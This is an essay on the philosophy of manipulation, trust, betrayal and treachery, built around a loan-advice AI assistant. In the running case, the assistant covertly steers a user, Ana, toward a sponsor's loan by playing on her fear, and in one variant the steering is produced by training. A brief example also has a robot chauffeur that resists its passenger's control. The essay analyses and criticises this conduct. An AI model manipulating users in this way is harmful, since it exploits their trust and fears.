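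Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators exploit our ability to act for reasons in order to make us respond badly to the reasons we have. His account does not rely on weakness of will. The target goes on reasoning, and the manipulator's plan depends on her doing so. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. The second possibility helps with Ana's case. Even if the sponsor's loan happened to be the best one available to her, Renzo can still say she was manipulated if she took it out of panic. It remains unsettled which reasons count. The boy has a social reason to smoke and a medical reason not to, and whether he has responded badly depends on how these compare.

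In a 2025 book, Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept. An influence counts as manipulation if it sufficiently resembles the clearest examples, and no fixed set of features is both necessary and sufficient. He thinks the examples share the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. Among other things, an influence fits this metaphor better the more it exploits psychological weaknesses, the less transparent it is, or the further it departs from what people would expect in the situation. On this view, a hard sell that people expect at a used-car lot might count as manipulation when it comes from their accountant.

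Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, think manipulation is worth studying even if a view like Cohen's is right and manipulative acts have no element in common. They borrow Sophie Grace Chappell's comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly what it takes to be one. But they also point out that if manipulative acts have no common element, there cannot be one moral reason against all of them. The dispute continues, and De Marco and Davies (2026), in *Manipulation*, introduce an exchange in which Noggle and Cohen respond to each other's views.

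The company's instruction in Ana's case is manipulative on nearly all of these accounts, so the choice between them makes little difference there. The choice matters more for open pressure, such as an app that sends ten reminders a day about an unfinished loan application. The reminders are pressure but not hidden influence, and on the Mistake Account they manipulate a user only if she gives in against her better judgement.

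### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudges

Manipulation is one of several ways in which a lender might get Ana to take a loan.

- Rational persuasion: the lender shows her, accurately, that its loan would cost her less than the alternatives.
- Deception: it advertises a low monthly payment and leaves out a large fee at the end, so that she believes the loan is cheaper than it is.
- Coercion: it threatens to call in an older debt of hers unless she takes the new loan too.
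- Nudging: it preselects the repayment period that would cost her least, which she can change with one tap.
- Manipulation: it keeps bringing up eviction so that she won't stop to compare lenders.

Deception is the hardest of these to separate from manipulation. Sunstein's *Manipulation* gives a standard definition of deceiving people as intentionally causing them to hold false beliefs. He notes that this doesn't require a false statement, since an airline can advertise a ticket for "just $199" without mentioning another $100 in fees. On Noggle's trickery account, all deception is manipulation. Cohen thinks the two differ in how the false belief comes about. Roughly, a deceiver supplies misleading evidence, while someone who causes a false belief by impairing another person's reasoning manipulates without deceiving. A lender who rushed Ana until she misread an accurate contract might be an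 example. Vladimir Krstić has criticised Cohen's distinction.

Coercion is usually easier to recognise than manipulation. Sunstein observes that coercion typically depends on transparency, because a thief who demands your money or your life has to make the threat clear.

A nudge, in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, is a subtle, non-coercive change to how people encounter a choice, made to help them choose better. For example, a surgeon may say that an operation has a 90% survival rate because patients are less likely to agree if they hear that 10% die. Some people defend such nudges on the grounds that the surgeon has to frame the odds one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car where passengers can't help bumping into one another, and one of them uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused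 because some bumping was inevitable, and the surgeon likewise needs a better defence than that some framing is inevitable. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. The charge of manipulation seems weak when a nudge only makes information easier to understand, and stronger when it works because people aren't thinking carefully.

### What a manipulator has to intend

A manipulator may intend to influence someone, to do so by faulty means such as a false impression or an exaggerated fear, and to harm that person. These three intentions are easy to confuse.

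Most philosophers hold that manipulation requires at least an intention to influence. Marcia Baron imagines someone who apologises for manipulating a friend and adds that he didn't mean to and never realised he was doing it. According to Jongepier and Klenk, she explains that this sounds strange because it implies that people can manipulate unintentionally. But teachers and honest advisers also intend to influence people, so this intention cannot distinguish manipulators from them.

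Noggle argued in 1996 that a person acts manipulatively only if he intends to lead someone else astray. Baron thinks this requirement is too strong. In her view, a person is manipulative if he aims to get someone else to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it, even if he is unaware of that aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. The presents seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this.

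These are good reasons to think that people can manipulate others without doing so deliberately. Manipulation is deliberate only if the manipulator intends to influence the target through the fault itself. He doesn't have to think of what he is doing as manipulation. It is enough that he means to make her more frightened than he thinks she has reason to be, or to keep her from noticing something that he expects would change her mind. Joan does not meet this condition, at least consciously, and neither does someone who is merely reckless.

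Manipulation can be deliberate without any intention to harm. A doctor who exaggerates a risk to get a patient to quit smoking wants to help him, but she still manipulates him deliberately, because she intends to influence him through an exaggerated fear. The company's instruction to play on Ana's fear is likewise deliberate, even if the company sincerely believes that the sponsor's loan is a good product.

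In the version of her case where training produced the steering without anyone asking for it, the developers intended to influence users but apparently did not intend to frighten them. They did not act manipulatively on Noggle's 1996 account, but they may have on Baron's if they were reckless. Michael Klenk could also count them as manipulators, because he thinks manipulators are careless about whether they give people good reasons.

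Bělohrad argues that an attempt does not have to succeed to count as manipulation, just as a lie nobody believes is still a lie. On this view, the company would have manipulated Ana even if she had closed the app unmoved, though in ordinary speech we would probably say it had only tried to.

Deliberate intent can be difficult to prove. Noggle points out that to know whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, we would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that we can seldom be sure about strangers. A company's intent may be easier to prove than a stranger's, because an instruction to play on users' fears probably has to be written down somewhere.

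### Why manipulation is usually wrong

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that murder is defined as wrongful killing. That definition would leave little to explain. Allen Wood argues that we should be able to cite manipulation as a reason for condemning something. Jongepier and Klenk add that if manipulation were wrong by definition, the claim that social media is bad because it is manipulative would lose much of its force. Wood also describes a politician whom we might well applaud for silencing a heckler through skilful manipulation when he could have called security.

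Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the case of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. A common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, meaning wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the case against it. A football player who feints to the left does not wrong the defender, because misdirection is part of the game. The interrogator arguably still has a reason not to manipulate the prisoner, and so ought to use an honest method if one would work as well, but finding the bomb matters more. Baron defends a view of this sort. Cohen, who counts much everyday tact as manipulation, rejects the presumption.

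Harm partly explains why manipulation is wrong. Manipulators often harm their targets for their own benefit, which makes the manipulation worse. But manipulating someone for her own good also seems to need a justification, and it wouldn't if harm were the whole explanation. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) makes a broader argument from welfare, that manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are affected with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less. This is a good reason to distrust even well-meaning manipulators. The argument is weaker when the outsider is well informed. An assistant that has read a year of Ana's bank transactions may understand her finances better than she does.

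A more popular explanation is loss of autonomy, meaning control over one's own decisions. Sarah Buss objects that manipulators leave the choice to their targets and usually count on them to make it. One reply is that people have less control over a choice if someone has tampered with the beliefs and feelings behind it. On this explanation, Ana has a complaint even if the sponsor's loan was the cheapest she could have found.

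In a harder case for the autonomy explanation, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He is supporting her own decision, and she may have more control over her life as a result. Yet helping her honestly would have been better, which suggests that he has still done something to regret. The most plausible answer is that he interferes with her decision at that moment even though he protects her autonomy in the long run. Some philosophers would reject this because they think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

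Other explanations start from the idea that manipulators treat people as things. Claudia Mills says that manipulators use reasons as levers, so a bad reason may serve them as well as a good one. Renzo argues that manipulators use their target's own agency as a means to their ends. This applies to Irving as well, since he has decided for Tonya that she will stick to her goal and has not left her free to choose whether and how to pursue it. Noggle has more recently given a simpler explanation, that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, but this may not capture why people often experience manipulation as a violation.

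Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when the manipulator infringes some independent right of the target's. To defend this view, she has to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, including the well-meant ones. But if Irving wronged Tonya, it is hard to say which of her rights he infringed, other than a right not to be manipulated.

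## When does manipulation breach trust, and when is it some other wrong?

Gibert's task is easier when the target trusts the manipulator. The manipulator owes the target whatever obligations he took on when he accepted or encouraged her trust, so if he manipulates her about those, she has a complaint that doesn't depend on any special right against manipulation. But people also manipulate others who don't trust them, and people who are trusted can fail in many ways that don't involve manipulation.

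The philosopher Patricia Greenspan mentions an advertisement that tells readers, "You can help this child, or you can turn the page", and imagines a version that singles out one reader, who would then feel that by her own standards she has to give. This could work even if she had never heard of the charity and suspected it of wasting money, because the advertisement plays on her conscience and doesn't depend on her trust.

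The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a clearer case, from Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in this way. He seems to have manipulated her as well as the officer, although she never believed him.

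Trust can also be breached without manipulation. In Kirton's example of the flatmates, Izzy promised to buy Maria dinner. If Izzy comes home with nothing and says that she couldn't be bothered, she has let Maria down, but she hasn't tried to influence her by any faulty means. If Izzy had never meant to go to the shop and had made the promise only to keep Maria at her desk, she would also have manipulated her.

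Manipulating a stranger can still be wrong. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, holds that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. Gibert's counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, and the reply points out that people disagree about whether manipulative tactics are acceptable there. If manipulation is wrong by default, someone who manipulates a stranger needs an excuse even though there is no trust to breach. Greenspan's own explanation covers both strangers and friends. She thinks that when the target has a complaint, it is that the manipulator has unfairly taken more than his share of power over the target's choice.

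### Trust as the means of influence

Greenspan calls manipulation "typically" a violation of trust, though more so in some relationships than in others. One of her examples suggests why. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens safely. Suppose they mutiny while he is tied up. They can do so easily because he trusted them enough to make himself helpless.

The mutineers don't manipulate Ulysses, since they overpower him and leave his judgement alone. But people who trust an adviser stop checking what he tells them and asking who profits from it, so he can influence them in ways a stranger could not. When a trustee uses this lack of scrutiny to manipulate someone, the same act is both manipulation and a breach of trust.

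Othello already trusts Iago when the play begins, and Iago's hints about Desdemona work because Othello thinks him honest. If an enemy had made the same remarks, Othello would probably have ignored them. An enemy could have planted the handkerchief, though. Iago fails Othello in both, but only the hints depend on Othello's trust in him. A rough test is therefore whether the influence would have worked if the target had thought it came from a stranger.

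A trustee's manipulation can breach trust even when it fails this test. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes Mark, who cooks horribly and takes rejection badly. He tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. She may be fully on her guard, and the threat works only because she cares about him. Yet Mark seems to have failed her in a way that a stranger could not, because people who let others care for them normally take on some responsibility not to exploit that care. So the use of a lowered guard explains why manipulation and breach of trust so often go together, but it doesn't cover every case in which they do.

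Trust earned in one matter can also lower someone's guard in another. Suppose an accountant who has handled a client's taxes well for years recommends an investment fund without mentioning that her brother runs it. The client never asked her to choose his investments. But by offering advice as his accountant, she accepts responsibility for its honesty, and she is counting on him to trust it as he trusts her tax advice.

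### Winning trust in order to use it

Noggle groups swindlers with Iago because both lead their victims astray. But Iago exploits trust Othello already has in him, whereas a confidence trickster usually has to create it first. Suppose he joins a woman's church, pretends to be from her home town, borrows £20 and repays it promptly. A month later she gives him her savings to invest, and he disappears.

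When he lied about his home town, he wronged her by deceiving her, but he didn't breach her trust, because she didn't yet trust him with anything. He did breach it when he took her money, if not before. The relationship was a fraud from the start and he never meant to invest a penny, but he had agreed to look after her money. A person who makes a promise insincerely is still bound by it, because otherwise the least honest people would owe the least.

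Manipulation into trust therefore often has two stages, and only the second is clearly a breach. If the police arrest the trickster the evening before his victim is due to hand over her savings, he has lied to her and gained her confidence, but he hasn't misused her money, because he never received it.

In another kind of case, someone manipulates his way into trust and then deserves it. A doctor pretends to share a frightened patient's love of sailing, wins his confidence, and treats him honestly and well. Baier's idea that proper trust should survive both parties' becoming aware of it helps somewhat here. Greenspan reads it as a transparency test, under which trust is appropriate if it would survive the trustor learning which of her traits the other person is counting on. The patient's trust may pass if it now rests on the doctor's skill, and he may laugh when he learns about the sailing.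 If the patient would have left on learning the truth, his trust was defective from the start, even though the doctor never neglected his treatment.

Passing the test doesn't clear the other person of wrongdoing. Greenspan imagines a professor known for high standards, whose colleagues put her in charge of a tenure decision because they don't want to be seen criticising the candidate. She may know exactly what they are doing, approve of her own high standards and even share their opinion of the candidate, yet still resent being used.

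### Treachery

The arrested trickster did more than tell a few lies, even though he never got the money. *Machine Learning Manipulation as Treachery*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, offers one explanation. It defines treachery as deception that aims to gain power over the victim by co-opting her agency, which means getting her own actions to help give the deceiver that power. On this account, treachery is a wrong whether or not the deceiver ever uses the power, though other considerations may outweigh it.

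The article's main case is data companies such as Facebook, which use machine learning to find patterns in people's personal data, including when they are most vulnerable. The article focuses on how the companies collect this data, whereas most critics have asked how they wrong users by later influencing them. It argues that the companies led users to believe that recommendation systems existed to personalise their experience, when the primary purpose was to discover their vulnerabilities. If so, users helped to expose their own weaknesses each time they clicked on something, because they thought they were improving their recommendations.

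The article rejects four other explanations of the wrong as inadequate: inauthenticity, lack of informed consent, deception about commercial intent, and domination. A user may know that a platform exists to make money and still not suspect that it is learning when she is at her weakest. And domination doesn't require deception, since a bully can acquire power over someone without lying.

Suppose a locksmith tells a customer that he needs her key to check the lock, then secretly copies it. He never enters her house, and eventually he loses the copy. It still seems clear that he has wronged her, apparently because he got her to hand over the means of getting into her house. The lie alone doesn't explain the wrong. If he had lied only because he was curious about old keys, the lie would have been just as false and the wrong much smaller. The risk of burglary can't be the whole explanation either,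 since a careless locksmith who leaves her key lying around may expose her to a greater risk without being treacherous.

Treachery therefore differs from breach of trust in two ways. First, it doesn't require an established trust relationship, because the deception may create the trust. Second, it is complete once the deceiver has the power, whereas a trustee breaches trust only by failing in something he has taken on. The arrested trickster is at least attempting treachery before he has any savings to steal.

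Whether a data company has been treacherous depends heavily on its primary purpose. A company might reply that it wanted to predict what people would click on and learned about their vulnerabilities as a by-product. If so, it may have exposed its users just as much without being treacherous. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, discuss the use of AI to analyse people's data and target interventions that shape their behaviour. They argue that objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are all stronger when directed at the structure of the whole system rather than at what one company did to one user. Their criticism seems better suited to a system in which nobody lies. When a company does lie, the charge of treachery seems more apt because it explains why a particular user has a complaint against that company.

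### When a breach is also a betrayal

A friend who sells your secrets and a friend who forgets your lunch have both let you down, but only the first has obviously betrayed you. In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, Rowland Stout argues that every betrayal is a breach of trust, but that many breaches are not betrayals because betrayal requires a failure of loyalty.

Stout's argument begins by defining trust as reliance within a collaboration. On his view, you trust someone when you do your part in a joint activity on the assumption that they will do theirs. Kant's neighbours did not trust him to take his walk on time, because they and Kant were not doing anything together. Two soldiers on opposite sides can collaborate, however, because a surrender requires one to give himself up and the other to accept. He also thinks that telling someone something requires both people, since the speaker has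 to say what he knows and the hearer has to accept it as true.

This idea helps explain manipulation by an adviser. When Izzy says she didn't go to the shop, Maria knows that Izzy hasn't done her part, so Maria can order a pizza. When an adviser manipulates someone, he seems to be doing his part by telling her what he knows, so she keeps doing hers by believing him. The manipulation works only while she thinks they are still engaged in the same activity.

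Stout argues that loyalty is essential to only some collaborations. He follows George Fletcher in saying that loyalty always involves a third party, such as another lover or an enemy nation, who competes with whoever you are loyal to. This explains why small changes to a case can make a large difference.

- The defender who misses the ball at the near post only lets his goalkeeper down. If a gambling syndicate had persuaded him to throw the game, he would have been disloyal to the team.
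- A journal editor has an agreement with an author. If the author misses the deadline, the editor may be annoyed. If the author finishes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may feel betrayed.
- A getaway driver who fails to steal a fast car lets the gang down. If she tells the police about the robbery, she betrays them. A passer-by who promises the gang to keep quiet and then tells the police breaches their trust, but he doesn't betray them because he was never one of them.

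The journal case is perhaps the least convincing, since some editors would regard it as rudeness. But the other two support Stout's claim that betrayal involves changing sides, and they explain why an honest mistake is not a betrayal even when it does great harm.

John Kleinig objects that loyalty need not involve a third party. A loyal friend may get up at two in the morning to fetch you when your car breaks down, even though nobody else is competing for the friend's help. Stout replies that this shows love more than loyalty. He says that failing to get out of bed is not a betrayal, but failing to defend a friend whom others are insulting is.

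Manipulation is a harder case. Imagine a husband who makes his wife doubt her own memory so that she will stop asking how he spends their money. He has no lover or rival cause, and just wants an easier life. It is natural to say that he has betrayed her, but he has not been loyal to a third party instead. Stout could count the husband's own interests as the third party, but then he would have to explain why Izzy did not betray Maria when she put her own comfort before Maria's dinner. The best answer may be that the husband works against his wife, while Izzy only neglects her flatmate. This keeps the idea that betrayal involves taking sides, but drops the requirement that the traitor always take someone else's side.

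If this is right, manipulation within a trust relationship is more likely than a simple failure to be a betrayal, because a manipulator often works against the person who trusts him. But manipulation isn't always a betrayal. A doctor who exaggerates a risk to make a patient stop smoking breaches the patient's trust in what the doctor says, but is still trying to help him.

### Breaches that nobody discovers

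Kirton distinguishes betrayal as an act from betrayal as a feeling, and the act can take place without the feeling. Manipulation can therefore breach trust even if the trustor never finds out or feels betrayed. If a breach required either, manipulators skilled enough never to be caught would breach nobody's trust.

Manipulation can wrong the trustor even if she never learns of it and things turn out well. This is partly because she would have good reason to be upset if she found out, and her discovery would only reveal a wrong that had already been done. Greenspan adds that the manipulator needs at least some of his target's trust to go on manipulating her, and that she can withdraw it if she doesn't accept the terms of the relationship. By concealing what he is doing, he prevents her from using the one sanction she has, so she keeps giving him the trust he uses against her.

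The husband in the earlier case seems to have wronged his wife even before she discovered what he had been doing. Someone who thinks that only experienced harm matters will disagree, because on that view a deceived person with a happy life has lost nothing.

### When the trustor suspects it

Judas betrayed Jesus, who expected it, though it seems harder to breach trust that the other person has already withdrawn. Stout explains this by distinguishing the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour. A climber may have no confidence in her partner's grip, but if she has nothing else to hold, she lets go of the rock and trusts him not to drop her. Similarly, Jesus may have lacked the attitude of trust towards Judas, but he trusted him to remain loyal by keeping him as an apostle and letting him stay close.

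This account works well for suspicion but less well for certainty. The climber can work on the assumption that her partner will hold on, because he might, but it is hard to see how Jesus could work on an assumption he knew to be false. Stout answers that people sometimes do their part in a joint project they know will fail, so that the failure will be somebody else's responsibility. People do this, but it is doubtful whether they are relying on the other person when they do. It may be simpler to say that Judas betrayed a loyalty he had accepted, whether or not Jesus still trusted him.

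When someone suspects manipulation, whether it breaches their trust depends largely on what they do next. Greenspan describes a colleague who always raises serious administrative matters just before you are due to teach, and whose visible agitation tends to make you agitated too. Eventually you notice the pattern and refuse to agree to anything on the spot. She thinks he still violates your autonomy if he makes you agitated, even though you can discount the feeling. But he is no longer exploiting your trust, because you have stopped trusting him in these matters. If you suspect him but are too busy to think it through and take his word that the matter is urgent, you have acted on trust, and he has abused it.

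### Manipulation for the trustor's own good

Some trust relationships allow some manipulation. Greenspan gives the example of cheering up a friend whose life has lately been depressing by drawing his attention to the good parts of it. If he is melancholy enough to want to dwell on his misfortunes, telling him the plan might ruin it. Similarly, a teacher may hide her doubts about her subject to interest beginners in it. Greenspan thinks we give friends and teachers some authority to do such things. She considers the suggestion that this sort of manipulation is justified only if the target would endorse both the end and the means.

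The means matter because good intentions do not determine what a person has been entrusted with, as in Baier's example of the babysitter who paints the nursery purple. The doctor who exaggerates the dangers of smoking goes wrong in a similar way. His patient came to him for both an accurate account of the risks and better health, and the doctor sacrificed the first for the second. If the patient had asked the doctor to say whatever would get him to quit, the exaggeration would probably not be a breach of trust.

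Usually nobody has discussed the means, and then it is less clear whether manipulation breaches trust. Few people tell their friends in advance how to cheer them up. A reasonable rule is to ask what people normally accept in that kind of relationship, and to be stricter when the stakes are high or when the trustee's role is to inform. In one of Klenk's examples, a school cafeteria manager puts the salad where pupils will take more of it. Even if Klenk is right to call this manipulation, it is unlikely to breach anyone's trust by this standard, because parents trust the manager to feed their children properly and arranging the food is part of his job.

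### Cohen's defence of manipulation

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) goes further and argues that manipulation, though often bad, is not inherently bad, and that it plays a central role in reducing friction between people. Cohen argues first that no feature that makes actions wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. Second, Cohen argues that manipulation is essential to a good human life because it helps people cooperate, get past psychological barriers and understand one another when rational persuasion would be useless or make things worse. On Cohen's view, for example, someone who puts an insecure guest at ease by non-rational means is manipulating her.

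According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss thinks that cultivating romantic love often involves, and may even require, a good deal of behaviour that we could aptly call manipulative. But if two people on a first date try to seem more relaxed than they are, it would be strange to say that they are breaching each other's trust.

The usual reply to Cohen is that his concept of manipulation is too broad. People generally mean to criticise an influence when they call it manipulative, so a definition that includes putting a guest at ease may describe something else. But even on Cohen's definition, breach of trust is one possible explanation of why wrongful manipulation is wrong. The guest hasn't asked her host for an objective assessment of her social skills. If she had, and he had agreed to give her one, his soothing remarks would break that agreement.

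It also matters whose difficulties the manipulation removes. Greenspan describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a kindness because he could have assigned a worse one. His employees may see exactly what he is doing, but they have to treat him as a benefactor, which makes it hard to complain. This reduces friction in the office, but mostly for the boss. Cohen accepts that manipulation is often bad, so he doesn't have to defend the boss.

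Cohen's argument is best taken as a reason not to treat every manipulative act by a trustee as a breach of trust. A budgeting assistant that greets a worried user cheerfully before telling her about an overdraft may be manipulating her slightly, in Cohen's sense, without failing her. But it would fail her if its cheerfulness kept her from taking the overdraft seriously.

### Working through Ana's loan

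To decide which of the first three variants of Ana's case is a breach, we have to say who the trustee is. We will assume it is the company that operates the app, and leave aside whether the assistant itself could be a trustee. Suppose the company has advertised the assistant as helping users find the loan that suits them best.

The conditions for established trust are then the same in all three variants. Ana depends on the assistant, lets it choose between loans and expects an honest answer. Through its advertising, and by having the assistant answer questions about loans, the company has taken on the job of advising her. She acts on that advice when she takes the loan. The variants differ in whether and how the company fails her.

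In variant 1, the assistant gets the repayments wrong. No company can promise that mistakes will never happen, but this one has taken on a responsibility to be reasonably careful. If it tested the assistant properly and the error was very hard to find, it should correct the mistake and perhaps compensate Ana, but it is hard to say that it breached her trust. If it knew that the assistant often got such sums wrong and advertised it anyway, it did breach her trust, like a builder who knowingly uses bad cement. On most accounts neither version is manipulation, because nobody intended to influence her through the error. Klenk might disagree about the second, since he thinks carelessness can be enough for manipulation. Even so, on Stout's account the company is more like the defender who misses the ball than the one who throws the game.

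In variant 2, the assistant recommends the sponsor's loan and says it is sponsored. The label gives Ana a reason to be wary of what might mislead her. Some users will still follow the recommendation because the app has been right about their bills, and the company may know this. But it has given them what they need to decide how far to rely on the recommendation, and it hasn't exploited anyone's fears. So the company hasn't manipulated them, and whether it has breached their trust depends on what it said before. If it had promised never to take money from lenders, it has openly broken that promise, as Izzy did. If it had promised only to find suitable loans, and this one is suitable, it has done nothing wrong. This assumes users can see the label. If the company prints it in pale grey at the bottom of the screen and hopes nobody reads it, the case is closer to variant 3.

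In variant 3, the company breaches Ana's trust by deliberately manipulating her. It has the assistant steer her covertly and play on her fear. The steering concerns the matter she asked about, which the company had taken on. It also passes the test for using her trust as the means. If a pop-up from an unfamiliar lender had warned her about the rent and urged her to sign at once, she would probably have closed it or compared its rates with others. Here she doesn't compare rates because she trusts the assistant giving the advice.

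This is true even if the loan turns out to be the cheapest available, because she relied on the company for an honest recommendation as well as a cheap loan. It is also true if she never finds out. If she half suspects that the app earns a commission but takes the loan anyway because the rent is due on Friday, she has still acted on trust, like the climber who lets go of the rock.

The company may also have betrayed her, but this is less certain. Stout's account requires the company to have taken a third party's side and to have committed itself to being loyal to Ana. The sponsor fits the role of third party well. If the company advertised the assistant as working only for its users, it had committed itself to loyalty and betrayed her by secretly working for a lender. If it presented the app as a marketplace with honest advice, it breached her trust without betraying her. The company may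 also have wronged her earlier. Suppose the assistant had spent months asking how she felt about money, supposedly to personalise its answers, when the company mainly wanted to learn when she was most frightened. That would have been treachery even if the sponsor had withdrawn and nobody had ever used the information.

Finally, suppose that Ana had never trusted the assistant with anything except arithmetic. She checks its sums, ignores its opinions and regards its remarks about loans as advertising, but one evening its warnings about the rent frighten her into signing. The company has still deliberately manipulated her, and she can object to that just as anyone frightened into a decision by an advertisement could. She can't say that the company breached her trust in the assistant's advice, because she had none. The instruction and the words on her screen are the same in both cases, so the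 difference between the two complaints lies in her relationship with the company.

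## Can a designed artificial agent be trusted, or only relied on?

In the verdicts on Ana's loan, the company that operates the app was the trustee. But Ana has never dealt with the company. She types her questions to the assistant, and if asked whose advice about money she trusts, she would probably name the assistant. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be a mistake.

### The case for mere reliance

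In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that this is a mistake because people can rely on AI, but it is not the kind of thing that anyone can trust, so it cannot be trustworthy.

Ryan lists five things that trust might involve. The trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, believes it is competent, and is vulnerable if it fails. She may feel betrayed if it lets her down, and expects it to act from a certain kind of motive. AI can meet the first three conditions. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident that it will get her home, have good evidence that it drives well, and be badly hurt if it doesn't. Ryan's objections concern the other two conditions, betrayal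 and motive.

On goodwill accounts, a trustee must be moved to act by the thought that someone is counting on it. Ryan argues that a system that feels nothing can't be moved in this way, and that even if developers make it behave as though it cared, its decisions still don't matter to it. On the accounts he calls normative, the trustee must understand what it has taken on, be free to refuse, and be a suitable target for blame. In his example, a friend asks you to keep a secret, then tells you he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. You should break his trust and call the police. A trustee must be able to make that kind of judgement and answer for it, and Ryan thinks AI can do neither.

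AI does satisfy what Ryan calls the rational account, on which trusting someone is just predicting that they will do what you are counting on them to do, whatever their motive. But Ryan thinks this is reliance rather than trust. He borrows O'Neill's argument that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but needn't agree about whether to trust them. People who sign peace treaties also sometimes trust enemies who have broken their word before.

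One of Ryan's examples comes from Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly, so he tells Johnny-Bot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take control of the car. Tavani says he would feel let down, but admits it would be unfair to accuse Johnny-Bot of betraying him, because its programming left it no alternative. Ryan concludes that AI can disappoint us but can't betray us.

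On Ryan's view, the machine never breaches anyone's trust. If it makes a harmful decision, the people who developed or used it without adequate precautions have committed the breach. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy would help companies avoid responsibility. Andreas Matthias has argued that when a machine learns and acts on its own, nobody may have enough control over it to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a car manufacturer could hardly excuse a crash by saying the car had made its own decision.

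This argument applies to more accounts of trust than Ryan mentions. Holton requires a responsible agent, and Hawley requires someone who can have a commitment. Even Hardin requires a trustee with interests of its own that can encapsulate the trustor's. If nothing matters to an assistant, it meets none of these requirements. It can be trusted only on the account that treats trust as bare prediction, which Ryan rejects because it ignores motives. Someone who thinks trust doesn't depend on motives will say that he has assumed what he needed to prove.

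Parts of his description of AI are also dated. He limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and says these systems act on criteria set by their designers. That poorly describes a chatbot that will discuss almost anything and whose developers often can't predict what it will write. But the argument that AI doesn't care about the user doesn't depend on AI being predictable, so anyone who wants to show that a chatbot has goodwill still has to show that it can care about something.

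### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen gives the most developed reply to this kind of argument in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, where he denies that a trustee has to be an agent. He accepts that goodwill and commitment accounts describe one form of trust, but thinks people can have another form towards a climbing rope, a phone or the ground.

On this account, trusting something to do a job means having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. You are disposed to accept straight away that it will work and to resist reopening the question. This attitude can survive the occasional doubt. If you trust a friend about films and catch him in one mistake about a cast list, you will probably go on believing what he tells you about other films.

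Nguyen's best evidence that this kind of trust differs from reliance comes from a car accident. Another driver lost control on a narrow country road and hit him head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their motives, but he could no longer put them out of his mind. Novice climbers may know that modern ropes almost never break, yet still worry about the rope halfway up a wall. One training method is to have them jump off again and again until falling bores them. They already had evidence that the rope would hold, and the practice lets them stop thinking about the rope.

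Nguyen argues that people need this attitude because they can't check everything. If you had to verify each memory before acting on it, you would get very little done. When you trust something outside yourself, you let it feed directly into your thinking, much as your memories do. Ana did this when she gave up her spreadsheet. She no longer asks whether the assistant has the bills right, so on Nguyen's account she trusts it about bills, whatever is going on inside it.

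Nguyen compares betrayal by an object to the way people talk of being betrayed by their memory or their hands. No promise is involved, but people depend on their memory so closely that its failure feels like a part of themselves turning against them. He thinks tools can become parts of us in a similar way. If a bookshelf collapses, its owner is annoyed, but if her computer mouse starts moving erratically while she works, she reacts more sharply. He does not claim that the mouse deserves moral criticism.

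Nguyen's account has awkward consequences for trust between people. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, notes that Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would appear. Nguyen can accept this, since he allows two forms of trust, but then the neighbours have a kind of trust that gives them no claim on Kant. Viehoff also mentions Gordon's cases, in which people seem to trust someone while still monitoring him.

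So a machine can betray a user in Nguyen's sense, but that isn't enough for a breach of trust in the sense used so far, which requires someone who can answer for it. When the ground gives way under a walker, there may be nobody to complain to. Nguyen's account is more helpful for explaining how manipulation through a machine works. He and his spouse keep a shared shopping list in a Google document, and whichever of them is at the shop buys what is on it. Google could therefore change what he buys by adding or deleting an item. Someone who stops questioning a tool also stops questioning whoever can alter it, and may never have thought about those people.

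### What do we need the concept for?

Viehoff thinks ordinary speech won't settle the dispute, because people say they trust Google Maps and philosophers disagree about whether they mean it literally. He proposes asking which concept of trust would be best to have, an approach known as conceptual engineering. Astronomers did something like this in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" because it fitted their best theories of how planets form, even though it excluded Pluto.

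Viehoff expects a concept of trust to distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, make sense of how they feel when trust fails, and allow for both distrust and the mere absence of trust. He compares concepts restricted to full agents with concepts that also apply to machines. He thinks neither would be clearly better if everyone knew which concept they were using. The restricted concepts draw attention to other people's motives and commitments, and the broader ones to how far we have let something into our lives without checking it.

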